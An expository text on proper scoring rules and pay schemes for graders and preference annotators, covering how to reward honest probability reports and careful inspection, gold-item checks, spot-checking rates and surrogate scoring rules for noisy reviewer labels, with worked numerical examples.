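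The proof resembles the one for probabilities. In the part of the penalty that depends on the report, y appears only multiplied by the slope φ′(x). Averaging over the grader's belief therefore replaces y with its mean, and no other feature of the belief affects which report is best. For a yes-or-no label, recorded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability of "yes", so the Brier and logarithmic rules belong to this family.

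Different choices of φ penalise the same mistake differently. With a mean of 3.25, reports of 2.5 and 4 both add 0.56 to the expected squared error. With φ(x) = x ln x, reporting 2.5 adds 0.103 to the expected penalty and reporting 4 adds 0.075. An organiser who worries more about ratings that are too low could use φ(x) = x ln x without giving honest graders a reason to inflate their ratings.

*A Characterization of Scoring Rules for Linear Properties* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2012) extends this to linear properties, which are expected values of one or more quantities calculated from the outcome. Examples include the expected rating, the probability of a rating of 4 or 5, and a combination such as an expected rating for accuracy and one for clarity. The paper shows that every proper scoring rule for a linear property can be written as a Bregman divergence. In a talk on the result, Frongillo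 (2012) proved the easier direction, that every such divergence makes the true expected value the best report, using the same averaging step as above.

An organiser who needs only a few expected values can therefore ask for those instead of the full distribution. In the example, the grader would report 3.25 for the expected rating and 0.55 for the probability of at least 4, and the organiser could add the two squared errors to score the report. Absolute error falls outside this family because the median is not a linear property.

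### Choosing between two answers

Developers often show a grader two answers, A and B, and ask which is better. If they reward the grader for matching a reference choice, they can't tell whether it is 51% or 99% sure of B, just as with yes-or-no labels. Changing the penalties only changes how sure the grader must be to choose B.

A preference probability contains more information than a single verdict. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers B. It separates an even split from an 80–20 split, while a single verdict may be the same for both. The organiser can score the forecast against one random annotator's choice without knowing the split, because that choice is recorded as 1 for B and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the share who prefer B.

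Li and colleagues compared two ways of spending the same annotation budget on training AI judges. They trained some judges with a Brier reward on a single label for each of 50,000 prompts, and others to imitate the average of ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error against the vote shares on separate test items was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten. Because the training methods also differed, the result does not isolate the effect of spreading the labels over more prompts. The annotators were another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment tested forecasts of a simulated panel.

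A forecast of what a panel will prefer is different from the grader's own preference. Suppose a grader prefers A but thinks 80% of the panel will prefer B. If the organiser asks "How strongly do you prefer B?" and scores the reply against a panel member's choice, the grader does best by answering 0.8. No later outcome can show what the grader preferred, so a score based on panel choices rewards only the forecast. An organiser who wants to collect minority opinions would be rewarding graders for hiding them. It is better to ask for the preference and the forecast separately and score only the forecast.

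The question should also specify which panel result the grader should forecast. If 60% of a large population prefers B, the probability that one random member prefers B is 0.60. The probability that a majority prefers B is about 0.65 for a panel of three and 0.75 for a panel of eleven. If the organiser scores the majority vote, a grader who forecasts the population share will look underconfident.

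A forecast of 0.6 can also come from two different beliefs. One grader may be sure that 60% of the population prefers B, while another thinks the share is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. A score based on one panel member's choice cannot reward graders for reporting this difference. If two members judge each item, the organiser can also ask for the probability that they agree and score it with the Brier score. The first grader should then report 0.52 and the second 0.70.

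### Coarse scales and rounding

Many grading forms allow only a few possible reports, such as whole stars or confidence in steps of 25%. The grader then does best by choosing the report with the smallest expected loss. A strictly proper rule still rewards honesty as far as the scale allows, but it can no longer elicit the grader's exact belief, because a range of beliefs leads to the same report.

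Under the Brier score, the best choice is the nearest available probability. With steps of 25%, everyone with a belief between 0.625 and 0.875 should report 0.75. Rounding lowers each grader's expected score by at most 0.016, so graders will hardly notice it, but the organiser can no longer see how beliefs differ within each range. Averaging many graders' reports may not recover those differences. If all the graders expect an average rating of 3.25 and the form accepts only whole stars, squared error leads them all to report 3.

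The best way to round a belief depends on the scoring rule. If a form offers only 0.5 and 0.9, a grader whose belief is 0.72 should report 0.9 under the Brier score, but 0.5 under the logarithmic rule, where the boundary is about 0.73. The logarithmic rule works especially badly on a scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A grader who is 99% sure should report 75%, because a wrong 100% carries an unlimited penalty, so the end points should be 1% and 99%.

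The organiser can also give graders a reason to misreport by rounding reports before scoring them. If the software cuts 0.79 down to 0.7, a grader whose true estimate is 0.79 does better by writing 0.8. The organiser should score the number as written and round it only for display.

For yes-or-no outcomes, an organiser can choose the probabilities at which graders should switch answers to suit the decisions they need to make. Suppose the form offers "reject", "check" and "accept", and the organiser wants graders to switch at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 that the answer they are grading is correct. "Reject" can score 0 either way. "Check" can score 0.5 if the answer is correct and −0.5 if it is not, and "accept" can score 0.6 and −1.4. Moving from "check" to "accept" then gains 0.1 if the answer is correct and loses 0.9 if it is not, so it raises the grader's expected score only when the probability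 is above 0.9. The organiser also doesn't have to guess what probability each grader associates with a word such as "likely".

With three or more possible outcomes, some multiple-choice questions have no suitable score. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) shows that a suitable score exists exactly when the beliefs assigned to each answer form a power diagram. Each answer in a power diagram has a point and a weight, and each belief belongs to the answer with the smallest squared distance from the belief to its point, minus its weight. This makes the boundaries between answers straight. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) gives an example with forecasts of sun, rain or snow. Asking for the most likely weather produces a power diagram, but the paper also shows a division of the same beliefs that isn't a power diagram,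 so no score can elicit it.

If confidence in a rating means small variance, an organiser can't properly score a choice of "high", "medium" or "low" confidence from one observation of each item. A grader certain of 1 and a grader certain of 5 should both choose "high", but a grader who thinks 1 and 5 are equally likely has the largest variance possible on the scale and should choose "low". *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) gives "high", "medium" and "low" variance as an example of a question that an organiser can score with several observations of each item.

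## Making careful inspection worth the grader's effort

Under a strictly proper rule, a grader who has not read an answer does best by honestly reporting how little they know. They have a reason to read it only if reading raises their expected score enough to outweigh the effort. How much reading raises the score depends on the same convex function, G, that makes honesty the best choice.

### The value of inspecting an item

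Suppose a grader has a belief p₀ before reading an answer, and reading could leave them with any of several beliefs p. An honest grader expects a score of G(p₀) without reading. With reading, they expect the average of G(p) over the beliefs they might end up with. The value of inspecting is the difference:

V = average of G(p) − G(p₀)

The grader's possible beliefs after reading must average to p₀, because a grader who expects evidence to make them more confident on average should already be more confident. Since G is convex, V is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is positive whenever reading could change the grader's belief. V also equals the average Bregman divergence between p and p₀, which is the score a grader would lose on average by reading the answer and still reporting p₀. For the Brier score, V is the variance of the possible beliefs.

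Suppose a grader starts at a probability of 0.5 and expects inspection to move it to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. Under the Brier score, the expected score for honest reporting, G, is 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.91 at both 0.9 and 0.1, so inspection raises the expected score by 0.16. The organiser pays the score multiplied by a sum of money, the stake. If the grader values the effort of reading at 2 cents, the stake must be at least 12.5 cents to make inspection worthwhile. If the organiser scores only one item in ten, and the grader can't tell which, each scored item needs a stake of $1.25. The average pay per item stays the same, but the individual payments are larger. If a cap rules those out, the incentive falls in proportion to the share of items scored, as Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*.

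Inspection is worth less when the grader can already guess the label. In a batch where 95% of the answers are correct, even a reading that always reveals the truth has a Brier value of only 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The stake must then be about 42 cents to cover the 2-cent reading, and about $2 if 99% of the answers are correct. If the organiser keeps the same stake while the answers improve, graders will eventually do better by skipping the reading and reporting the average.

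The formula is an example of what economists call the value of information. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, points out that a proper score also measures the payoff of a rational decision-maker who acts on a prediction. In both settings, information has value only if it might change what someone does.

### The price of learning more than yes or no

Paying graders 1 for a correct yes-or-no label and 0 otherwise gives a stronger incentive to read than the Brier score does in the example, though both have the same range of pay. The grader's expected score rises from 0.5 when guessing to 0.9 after reading, a gain of 0.40, compared with 0.16 under the Brier score. A stake of 5 cents is therefore enough to cover the 2-cent effort, while the Brier score requires a stake of 12.5 cents. At these stakes, the careful grader earns an average of 4.5 cents per item, compared with 11.4 cents under the Brier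 score.

The organiser learns less for the money under label pay, because the grader reports only a yes or a no. Tickets, the small bets introduced earlier, show why the two schemes reward reading differently. Both schemes sell two tickets. The label scheme prices both at one half, where reading helps most because a grader who has not read the answer cannot tell whether to buy. The Brier score spreads its tickets evenly over all prices from 0 to 1. At a price of 0.8, reading helps much less. The grader would decline the ticket without reading, and if reading raises their belief to 0.9, buying it gains only 0.1. Tickets priced above 0.9 or below 0.1 add no incentive to read. They reward precision about beliefs more extreme than this grader ever holds, so the grader makes the same choice with or without reading.

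### Why kinked rules win when pay has a limit

Li and colleagues turned this comparison into an optimisation problem. They consider a forecaster who either makes the effort or doesn't, and look for the proper rule with the largest V whose scores stay between 0 and 1. Without that limit no rule would be best, because doubling every score would double the incentive. They say they took up the question because standard scoring rules had failed to motivate students who were grading each other's work.

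The best function is V-shaped, with straight sides and a corner at the belief the grader holds before reading. All the tickets then have the price at which an uninformed grader is undecided. At a starting belief of one half, this is the scheme that pays for correct labels. At other starting beliefs, the corner moves and the payments change with it.

Suppose 90% of the answers are correct, and the organiser asks a grader whether a particular answer is more or less likely than usual to be correct. A grader who says "more" earns 0.11 if the answer is correct and nothing if it isn't. A grader who says "less" earns 1 if the answer is incorrect and nothing if it is correct. A grader who doesn't read the answer earns 0.1 on average with either reply. Finding a wrong answer earns nine times as much as confirming a right one, which fits Li and colleagues' remark that good rules for peer grading reward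 students for spotting the rarer mistakes.

The table gives the value of four kinds of inspection under three schemes, all with scores between 0 and 1.

| Belief before | Possible beliefs after | Pay for a correct label | Brier score | Corner at the starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
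| 0.9 | 0.98 (80% likely) or 0.58 (20%) | 0 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 0.95 | 1 (95% likely) or 0 (5%) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.05 |

In the first two rows, the Brier value is the square of the best possible value, which is the worst case. Li and colleagues proved that if the best rule gives an incentive of c, the Brier score gives at least c² and sometimes no more. The ratio between the two incentives can therefore grow without limit as inspections move beliefs less. In the second row, a reading that costs 2 cents needs a stake of $2 under the Brier score and 20 cents under the kinked rule. In the last row the two values are almost equal, because the reading settles the question completely.

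The third row shows the danger of putting the corner in the wrong place. Rewarding correct labels gives the grader no incentive to do this reading, since they would say "correct" whatever they found. But the organiser does not need to know the starting belief exactly, since a corner at 0.8 would still give an incentive of 0.055. Li and colleagues show that an error in the assumed average lowers the incentive by at most three times the error, and that the organiser can estimate the average from past labels.

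An organiser who doesn't know the starting belief has less reason to abandon the Brier score. The same paper proves that no single rule chosen without that knowledge can guarantee more than a constant multiple of c², so the Brier score is then within a constant factor of the best. The constant in the proof is 32, which is too loose to decide between two rules in practice.

In theory, the organiser can have both strong incentives and strict propriety, because adding a small amount of the Brier score to a kinked rule makes it strictly proper. Li and colleagues conclude that the difference between proper and strictly proper does not matter for their purposes, but it matters a great deal to an organiser who wants accurate probabilities. The next table shows mixes of label pay and the Brier score for the grader who starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9 or 0.1. The last column shows how much the grader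 loses by claiming certainty at a belief of 0.9, when the stake is just high enough to cover a reading that costs 2 cents.

| Share of Brier score in the mix | Value of inspection | Stake needed | Cost of reporting 1 at a belief of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 5.0 cents | 0 |
| 10% | 0.376 | 5.3 cents | 0.005 cents |
| 50% | 0.28 | 7.1 cents | 0.036 cents |
| 100% | 0.16 | 12.5 cents | 0.125 cents |

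With 10% Brier, the rule is strictly proper, but a penalty of one two-hundredth of a cent is unlikely to influence anyone. Even under the full Brier score, the penalty is only an eighth of a cent. The choice of mix therefore depends on what the organiser needs, and an organiser who only needs a verdict on each answer has little reason to pay for the Brier part.

Kinked rules also give the grader no reason to take a second look when it can't move their probability past the kink. Suppose a first reading has moved the grader from 0.5 to 0.9, and a slower one would move them to either 0.98 or 0.58. Under a rule with its kink at 0.5, the slower reading adds nothing to the expected score, as in the third row of the first table, but it improves the expected Brier score by 0.026. Li and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case because it treats effort as all or nothing.

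### Several criteria or several items

Grading forms often list several criteria. Li and colleagues found that the obvious approach of scoring each one and averaging the results can give graders a very weak incentive to read carefully. Suppose a form has ten yes-or-no criteria, each with a starting belief of one half, and a careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each one. Under a kinked rule, careful reading raises the expected score on each criterion by 0.05, so it also raises the expected average by 0.05.

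The organiser could instead score only the criterion on which the grader's report gives the highest expected score. A grader who has not read the answer still expects 0.5. A careful reader has a 65% chance of settling at least one criterion and then scores 1, so reading raises the expected score by about 0.33. If the effort of reading costs 20 cents, the required stake falls from $4 to about 61 cents. Li and colleagues prove that the best rule of this type achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive, while averaging can fall short by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of criteria.

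The rule works because a single reading informs the grader about every criterion. If each criterion needs its own check, the grader can stop at the first one they are sure of. Hartline, Shan and colleagues study this harder problem in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022). In their main model, each task has a yes-or-no answer, with both equally likely at the start. Working on a task takes an amount of effort c and reveals the answer with probability p; otherwise the grader learns nothing.

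For a single task, where effort costs the grader c and succeeds with probability p, the cheapest scheme pays 2c/p for a correct answer, c/p for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If effort costs 2 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer pays 8 cents and "don't know" pays 4. A grader who does no work expects 4 cents, whether they guess or say "don't know". A grader who works expects 6 cents, which is also 4 cents after subtracting the cost of effort, so any slightly larger payment makes the work worthwhile.

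With many tasks and a fixed maximum payment, finding the best combination of tasks and payments is computationally hard. Hartline and colleagues show that the better of two simple schemes always comes within a constant factor of the best. The first adds up the scores for each task and caps the total at the maximum payment. It suits long batches in which graders settle many tasks, because their totals then cluster around a predictable value and the cap rarely matters. The second pays the full amount to graders who pass a threshold and nothing to the rest, which works better when successes are rare. Thresholds also create distortions near the pass mark, which the later discussion of pay covers.

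### Bonus contracts for preference annotators

All-or-nothing pay is easiest to justify when the organiser can check answers against a known truth. In *Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking*, Frangias, Lin and colleagues (2023) have workers compare pairs of items and pay a fixed sum to everyone who gets all the secretly verified pairs right. The lowest payment that makes effort worthwhile is the total cost of the work, divided by the probability that effort succeeds and again by the probability that the checks catch a guesser. If a worker makes 50 comparisons at 2 cents of effort each, and effort succeeds 80% of the time, that payment is $2.50 with one check, which a guesser passes half the time, and about $1.29 with five checks.

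Each check halves a guesser's chance of escaping detection, so the organiser needs only a few. With 1,000 workers, 13 shared checks catch every guesser with a probability of at least 97.5%, and 10,000 workers need only 17. The calculation assumes that a worker whose effort succeeds never makes a mistake, so a worker who makes one honest error on a checked pair loses the whole payment.

That assumption fails when annotators compare two model answers and reasonable people disagree about which is better. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who considers a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The company can't see η. It can check some labels against an expert's, but this tells it very little on close calls. If 60% of people prefer answer A, and the annotator and the expert each choose as a random member of the population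 would, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. If 80% prefer A, the careful annotator agrees 68% of the time.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many checked labels are needed to tell good annotators from poor ones on four sets of preference data. Three of the sets required between 100 and 500 checked labels per annotator, even with an ideal test that used the true preference probabilities. They point out that if an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford so much expert checking could have the experts do the annotation instead.

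The paper's alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and count how often they give the same label. An annotator who flips a coin will do so half the time. In the paper's simulations, a careful annotator does so 99% of the time, however divided the population is. The method's weakness is that it assumes careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading either one, and so will anyone who remembers their first label. Paying annotators for consistency gives them a reason to adopt these habits.

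The paper then examines how pay should depend on the checks. In a bonus contract, the annotator gets a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing a test, such as giving consistent labels on 90 of 100 repeated comparisons. In a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The paper measures how much worse off the company is under each contract than in an ideal arrangement where it observes quality directly.

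With n checks, the shortfall for annotators who dislike risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the linear contract and to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract. Going from 100 to 400 checks would therefore cut the linear shortfall to about a quarter of its size and the bonus shortfall to about 44%. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. These rates are for large n, so a company that makes only 20 checks can't use them to tell which contract is better.

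The difference comes from where each contract rewards extra care. Under a linear contract, every improvement in quality raises expected pay by the same amount. A bonus rewards improvement mainly near the pass mark, since an annotator who is almost sure to pass or fail gains little from trying harder. Annotators therefore settle a little above the pass mark, where they still risk missing the bonus, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. Frick and colleagues had earlier found that bonus contracts work best when annotators choose among a few fixed levels of quality. Linear contracts do better than bonuses when quality can vary continuously, which is more realistic for someone deciding how carefully to read.

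If annotators are indifferent to risk and the company can set any payments it likes, a linear contract achieves the ideal outcome with any number of checks. But the payments may have to be very large. When checks carry little information, as in the 60–40 example, pay has to rise about 25 times as steeply with the pass rate as it does for repeated comparisons. The company would have to offset this with a low or even negative base salary, and few annotators would accept a job in which they might owe money. Liu and colleagues estimated how informative the checks are from real preference data but simulated how annotators respond to pay, so nobody has yet shown that real annotators read more carefully under the linear contract.

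Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, also treat effort and honesty as choices that annotators make together. They say a pay scheme should have three properties, which they call "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", a form of "Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility" and "Effort Competitiveness". The first concerns stable patterns in which annotators report without informing themselves. The second is one of a standard family of conditions under which honesty is each annotator's best response when the others are honest. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but only "hope to prove" that it has all three properties.

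### Charging judges for time

Graders paid by the hour have the opposite incentive, because they lose nothing by reading for longer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a New York University experiment that countered this by deducting points for continuing a debate. Judges decided between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers and could quote short passages. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's final score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue.

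The value-of-inspection formula shows when to stop inspecting. Under this score, a further round is worth the expected fall in the judge's uncertainty, measured in bits, so the judge should request one only if that fall exceeds the round's 0.05 penalty. A round that moves the judge's belief from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 is worth 0.53 bits, more than ten times the penalty. At a belief of 0.9, a round that might lead to 0.98 or 0.58, with the probabilities in the earlier table, is worth 0.16 bits, so the judge should continue. If the round could only lead to 0.95 or 0.85, it is worth 0.02 bits, and the judge should stop. Above a belief of about 0.994, even a round that settles the question is worth less than the penalty.

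The judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates. In a third of the mistakes, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to their final reasoning. Michael and colleagues also found that judges were overconfident when they reported high probabilities. This overconfidence could explain some of the early stopping, because a judge who feels almost certain sees little to gain from another round.

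The judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored, so the experiment doesn't show whether paying by score would have made them more careful. Their incentive to score well was a leaderboard and a request to maximise their average. The researchers deducted points for extra rounds only from the judges, because otherwise a debater who expected to lose could have saved points by arguing badly to end the debate sooner.

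## Scoring against checked items and imperfect reference labels

The schemes so far need a reference label for every item they score, and trustworthy labels usually come from experts whose time costs more than the grader's. Organisers therefore check only a sample. They can mix gold items into each grader's batch, or have an expert label a random share of the items after the graders report. Either way, they score only the checked items and make each one count for more to compensate.

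### Why a sample is enough

Suppose the organiser checks each item with probability c, pays the score divided by c on checked items and pays nothing on the rest. The grader's expected pay per item is then the same as if the organiser had scored everything, so the same report is best. This works only if the grader can't tell which items will be checked.

The drawback is much noisier pay. For example, a grader might honestly report a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 answers and earn $1 times the Brier score on each. If every item is scored, expected pay is $91 with a standard deviation of $2.40. If the organiser instead checks one item in ten and pays ten times as much for each, expected pay is still $91, but the standard deviation rises to about $28. To reduce it, the organiser can pay 91 cents for every item and then, on checked items, add or deduct ten times the gap between the score and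 0.91. This cuts the standard deviation to $7.60 without changing the incentive. If exactly ten items are checked, pay can't fall below zero, even for a grader who scores zero on all of them.

Gold items are cheaper than later checks when there are many graders. An organiser can show 1,000 graders the same 20 gold items and buy only 20 expert labels, while checking five of each grader's items afterwards could take 5,000. But graders can warn each other about gold items that keep coming up. They can't do this with later checks, because the organiser chooses the sample only after they have finished grading.

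Gold items stop working when graders recognise them. The incentive to read an item is the probability of being scored on it, times the stake, times the value of inspection. In the earlier example, a stake of $1.25 on one item in ten just covered the grader's reading cost of 2 cents per item. If half the batch looks unlike gold and the grader puts the chance of being scored on those items at 5%, reading each one is worth only 1 cent, so the grader skips them. A grader who can spot every gold item will read only those and score well on them, while guessing on the other 90% of the batch.

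Gold items also need to have about the same share of correct answers as the rest. A report affects pay only if the item is gold, so the best report is the probability that the answer is correct given that the item is gold. Suppose 70% of ordinary answers are correct, but the organiser has made half the gold answers wrong to test vigilance. A grader notices a feature that is four times as likely to appear in a correct answer as in a wrong one. The probability that the answer is correct is then 0.90 if the item is ordinary and 0.80 if it is gold. A grader who knows about the mix does best by reporting 0.80, even though most such items are ordinary.

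### Finding gold items in preference data

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for gold items when annotators choose between two model answers. The right choice should be certain, because answers to close comparisons reveal little about how carefully an annotator worked. The item should also look like the others, so that annotators treat it with the same care.

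Their method uses a reward model, trained on people's choices to predict which answer they will prefer. It ranks all items by how far the predicted preference is from one half, and the organiser takes the top few tens, or up to a hundred. Experts can then remove any doubtful ones. The paper warns against using fewer items, citing work on how annotators can collude against gold items.

In most of the six preference datasets, the reward model agreed with over 90% of the recorded choices in the tenth of items it was most confident about. Some gold labels would therefore probably be wrong without the expert filter. In one dataset, the recorded choices came from GPT-4's ratings, so the agreement there is between two models.

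The two requirements conflict. If the organiser keeps only the clearest items, the gold set contains no close calls, and annotators who realise this have no reason to think hard about close calls. The problem is worse for an organiser who collects probabilities, because a report of 0.6 on a divisive item would never affect anyone's pay.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their gold items on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each annotator saw nine pairs of answers and picked the safer answer in each pair. They earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both of two hidden checks right. The instructions mentioned that there was a check. Half the annotators got gold items chosen by the reward model. The other half got the same two items with an added sentence that announced the check and told them which answer to select. The table gives their average accuracy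 on the other seven items.

| Type of check | Annotators who passed both | Annotators who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold items separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better. But each of the seven items is worth 14 points, so both gaps amount to less than one extra mistake per person. The researchers also suggest that gold items influence behaviour more strongly, but the comparison can't show this, because skilled annotators would pass more checks whether or not the bonus changed how anyone worked. One of the announced checks also told annotators to select an answer that gave advice on harassing an ex-partner, so anyone who followed the task and chose the safer answer would have failed it.

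The paper also extends the earlier result on bonus contracts to a much wider class of tests. As the organiser adds gold items, the chance of failing a good annotator falls only at the slow rate given earlier for bonuses, because annotators reduce their care towards the pass mark. If their care were fixed, the chance would fall exponentially.

### Checking some reports more often than others

An instructor who sees top marks for every answer to a very hard problem set might want to check those marks first. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, asked whether varying the checking rate with the reported marks saves work. In their model, students grade an assignment as good or bad, and a student earns a reward only if a teaching assistant checks the grade and agrees with it.

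Gao and colleagues had already found the lowest fixed checking rate that makes honest work the best choice whatever other students do, and had shown that adding comparisons between students would require more checks. With "good" as the more common grade, the rate is:

(cost of effort ÷ reward) ÷ (P(both see "bad") − P(student sees "good", assistant sees "bad"))

Suppose 70% of assignments are good, the student and the assistant each misjudge 10% of them, effort costs 2 cents and the reward is 25 cents. The checking rate is then 0.08 ÷ (0.25 − 0.09) = 0.5, so the assistant must check half the grades.

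Checking every grade at the same rate is wasteful because the main temptation is to write "good" on everything. With one student, the assistant can instead check 39% of "bad" grades and 20% of "good" ones, or only 27% of grades overall. Always writing "good" or always writing "bad" then earns the student no more than honest work.

The assistant checks the rarer grade more often because students in this model can only gain from a check, so frequent checks make a grade more attractive. If the organiser instead pays every student by default and deducts 25 cents for a disagreement, the two rates swap, so the assistant checks "good" grades more often, as the instructor would instinctively do. The assistant then has to check 33% of grades overall.

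When several students grade the same assignment, the scheme that minimises the assistant's workload sometimes leaves a student unscored even though the assistant has graded the work. Zarkoob and colleagues show that using every available check would increase the assistant's total workload. The organiser would have to check "good" and "bad" grades on the same assignment equally often, which would lose much of the scheme's saving in work.

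An organiser who collects probabilities can also vary the checking rate, but should divide each checked score by the rate that applied to that report. Otherwise graders can gain by choosing reports with a favourable rate.

### Two unequal models as a check on users

Some graders are unpaid and choose their own items. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows users two answers to their question and asks which is better. OpenAI can't plant gold items in these conversations or ask the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better on average. Attentive users should prefer the better model's answers more often than careless users do.

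If attentive users choose the stronger model with probability μ, and a user has attentiveness η between 0 and 1, that user chooses it with probability:

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62% and a careless one 50%. Over 50 comparisons, chance shifts how often a careless user picks the stronger model by about 7 percentage points, so the method can separate fully attentive users from careless ones but will misplace many of those in between.

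The company can't work out both a user's attentiveness and μ from users' choices alone, because a fully attentive user with μ at 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and μ at 1. To separate the two, the company can have its own staff compare a few tens of answer pairs and estimate μ from the results.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, with a reward model standing in for an attentive person. They estimated each user's attentiveness, dropped the fifth with the lowest estimates and trained a language model on the remaining users' choices. In four main comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the model before this training by 1 to 6 percentage points. When the same model generated both answers, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering. Dropping users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

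The simulated careless users chose at random, as the formula assumes. Real users may prefer the weaker model for good reasons, such as its shorter answers, and the filter would classify them as careless. The method doesn't assess individual choices, so a company can't use it to find which of an attentive user's labels are wrong. Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with points or badges, but this would give users a reason to pick whichever answer looks like the stronger model's work.

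### Forecasting the reviewer

Reviewers who check items also make mistakes, and graders score best by predicting those mistakes. Suppose a grader is 90% sure that an answer is correct, and the reviewer errs 20% of the time, whether the answer is correct or not. The reviewer will accept the answer with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The grader's expected Brier score is 0.808 if it reports 0.74 and 0.782 if it reports 0.9, so it should report 0.74.

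In general, write e⁺ for the probability that the reviewer rejects a correct answer and e⁻ for the probability that the reviewer accepts an incorrect one. A grader with belief p should report:

e⁻ + p(1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

In the example, this squeezes all beliefs into the range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the grader and the organiser both know the error rates, the organiser can ask for a forecast of the reviewer's label and convert it back to the grader's belief. Here, a forecast of 0.74 gives (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.9.

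Equal error rates do no harm if the organiser wants only a yes or a no, because the grader's forecast is above one half exactly when their belief is. Unequal rates do harm because they move the threshold away from one half. If the reviewer rejects 10% of correct answers but accepts 40% of incorrect ones, a grader rewarded for matching the reviewer should say "correct" whenever they believe the answer has more than a 0.2 probability of being correct.

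Reference-label errors do the most harm when they follow a pattern that graders can learn. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of correct answers, 40% of incorrect long answers and 5% of incorrect short ones. A grader who thinks a long answer and a short answer each have a 0.3 chance of being correct maximizes their expected score by reporting 0.57 for the long one and 0.32 for the short one. The difference comes only from the reviewer's leniency toward long answers, which the score rewards the grader for reproducing.

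### Correcting the score for known errors

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove the reason to forecast the reviewer. They start from any strictly proper rule S and look for a new score R that depends only on the report and the reviewer's label, but on average equals the score the grader would have earned against the truth. For a report q, this requires two equations, one for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer:

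(1 − e⁺)·R(q, 1) + e⁺·R(q, 0) = S(q, 1)

e⁻·R(q, 1) + (1 − e⁻)·R(q, 0) = S(q, 0)

The organiser knows everything in them except R(q, 1) and R(q, 0), and solving for these gives:

R(q, 1) = [(1 − e⁻)·S(q, 1) − e⁺·S(q, 0)] ÷ (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e⁺)·S(q, 0) − e⁻·S(q, 1)] ÷ (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

We can check the first equation by multiplying R(q, 1) by 1 − e⁺ and R(q, 0) by e⁺ and adding the results. The S(q, 0) terms cancel. The coefficient of S(q, 1) in the numerator is (1 − e⁺)(1 − e⁻) − e⁺e⁻, which simplifies to 1 − e⁺ − e⁻ and cancels the denominator, leaving S(q, 1). The second equation works the same way.

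A grader with belief p who reports q therefore has an expected score of p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0), the same as if the organiser knew the truth, so the best report is q = p. The proof assumes that, given whether the answer is correct, the reviewer's mistakes are independent of what the grader saw.

Starting from the Brier score, the table applies the rule to the grader with a belief of 0.9 and a reviewer who errs 20% of the time, whichever label is correct.

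| Report | Surrogate score if the reviewer accepts | Surrogate score if the reviewer rejects | Expected surrogate score | Expected Brier score against the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.884 | 0.808 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | −0.08 | 0.910 | 0.782 |
| 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.900 | 0.740 |

Under the surrogate rule, honest reporting again scores best on average, with the same 0.91 it would get with perfect labels. The grader doesn't need to know the reviewer's error rates, only to trust that the organiser has them right.

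The correction stretches the gap between the two possible scores, dividing it by 1 − e⁺ − e⁻. Here the gap grows from 0.8 to 1.33, so an honest grader loses more when the reviewer makes a mistake. With P as the probability that the reviewer accepts the answer, the variance of the score is:

P(1 − P)·(S(q, 1) − S(q, 0))² ÷ (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)²

The formula in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* gives twice the value calculated here, apparently by mistake. The formula in an earlier version of the work, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), agrees with this calculation.

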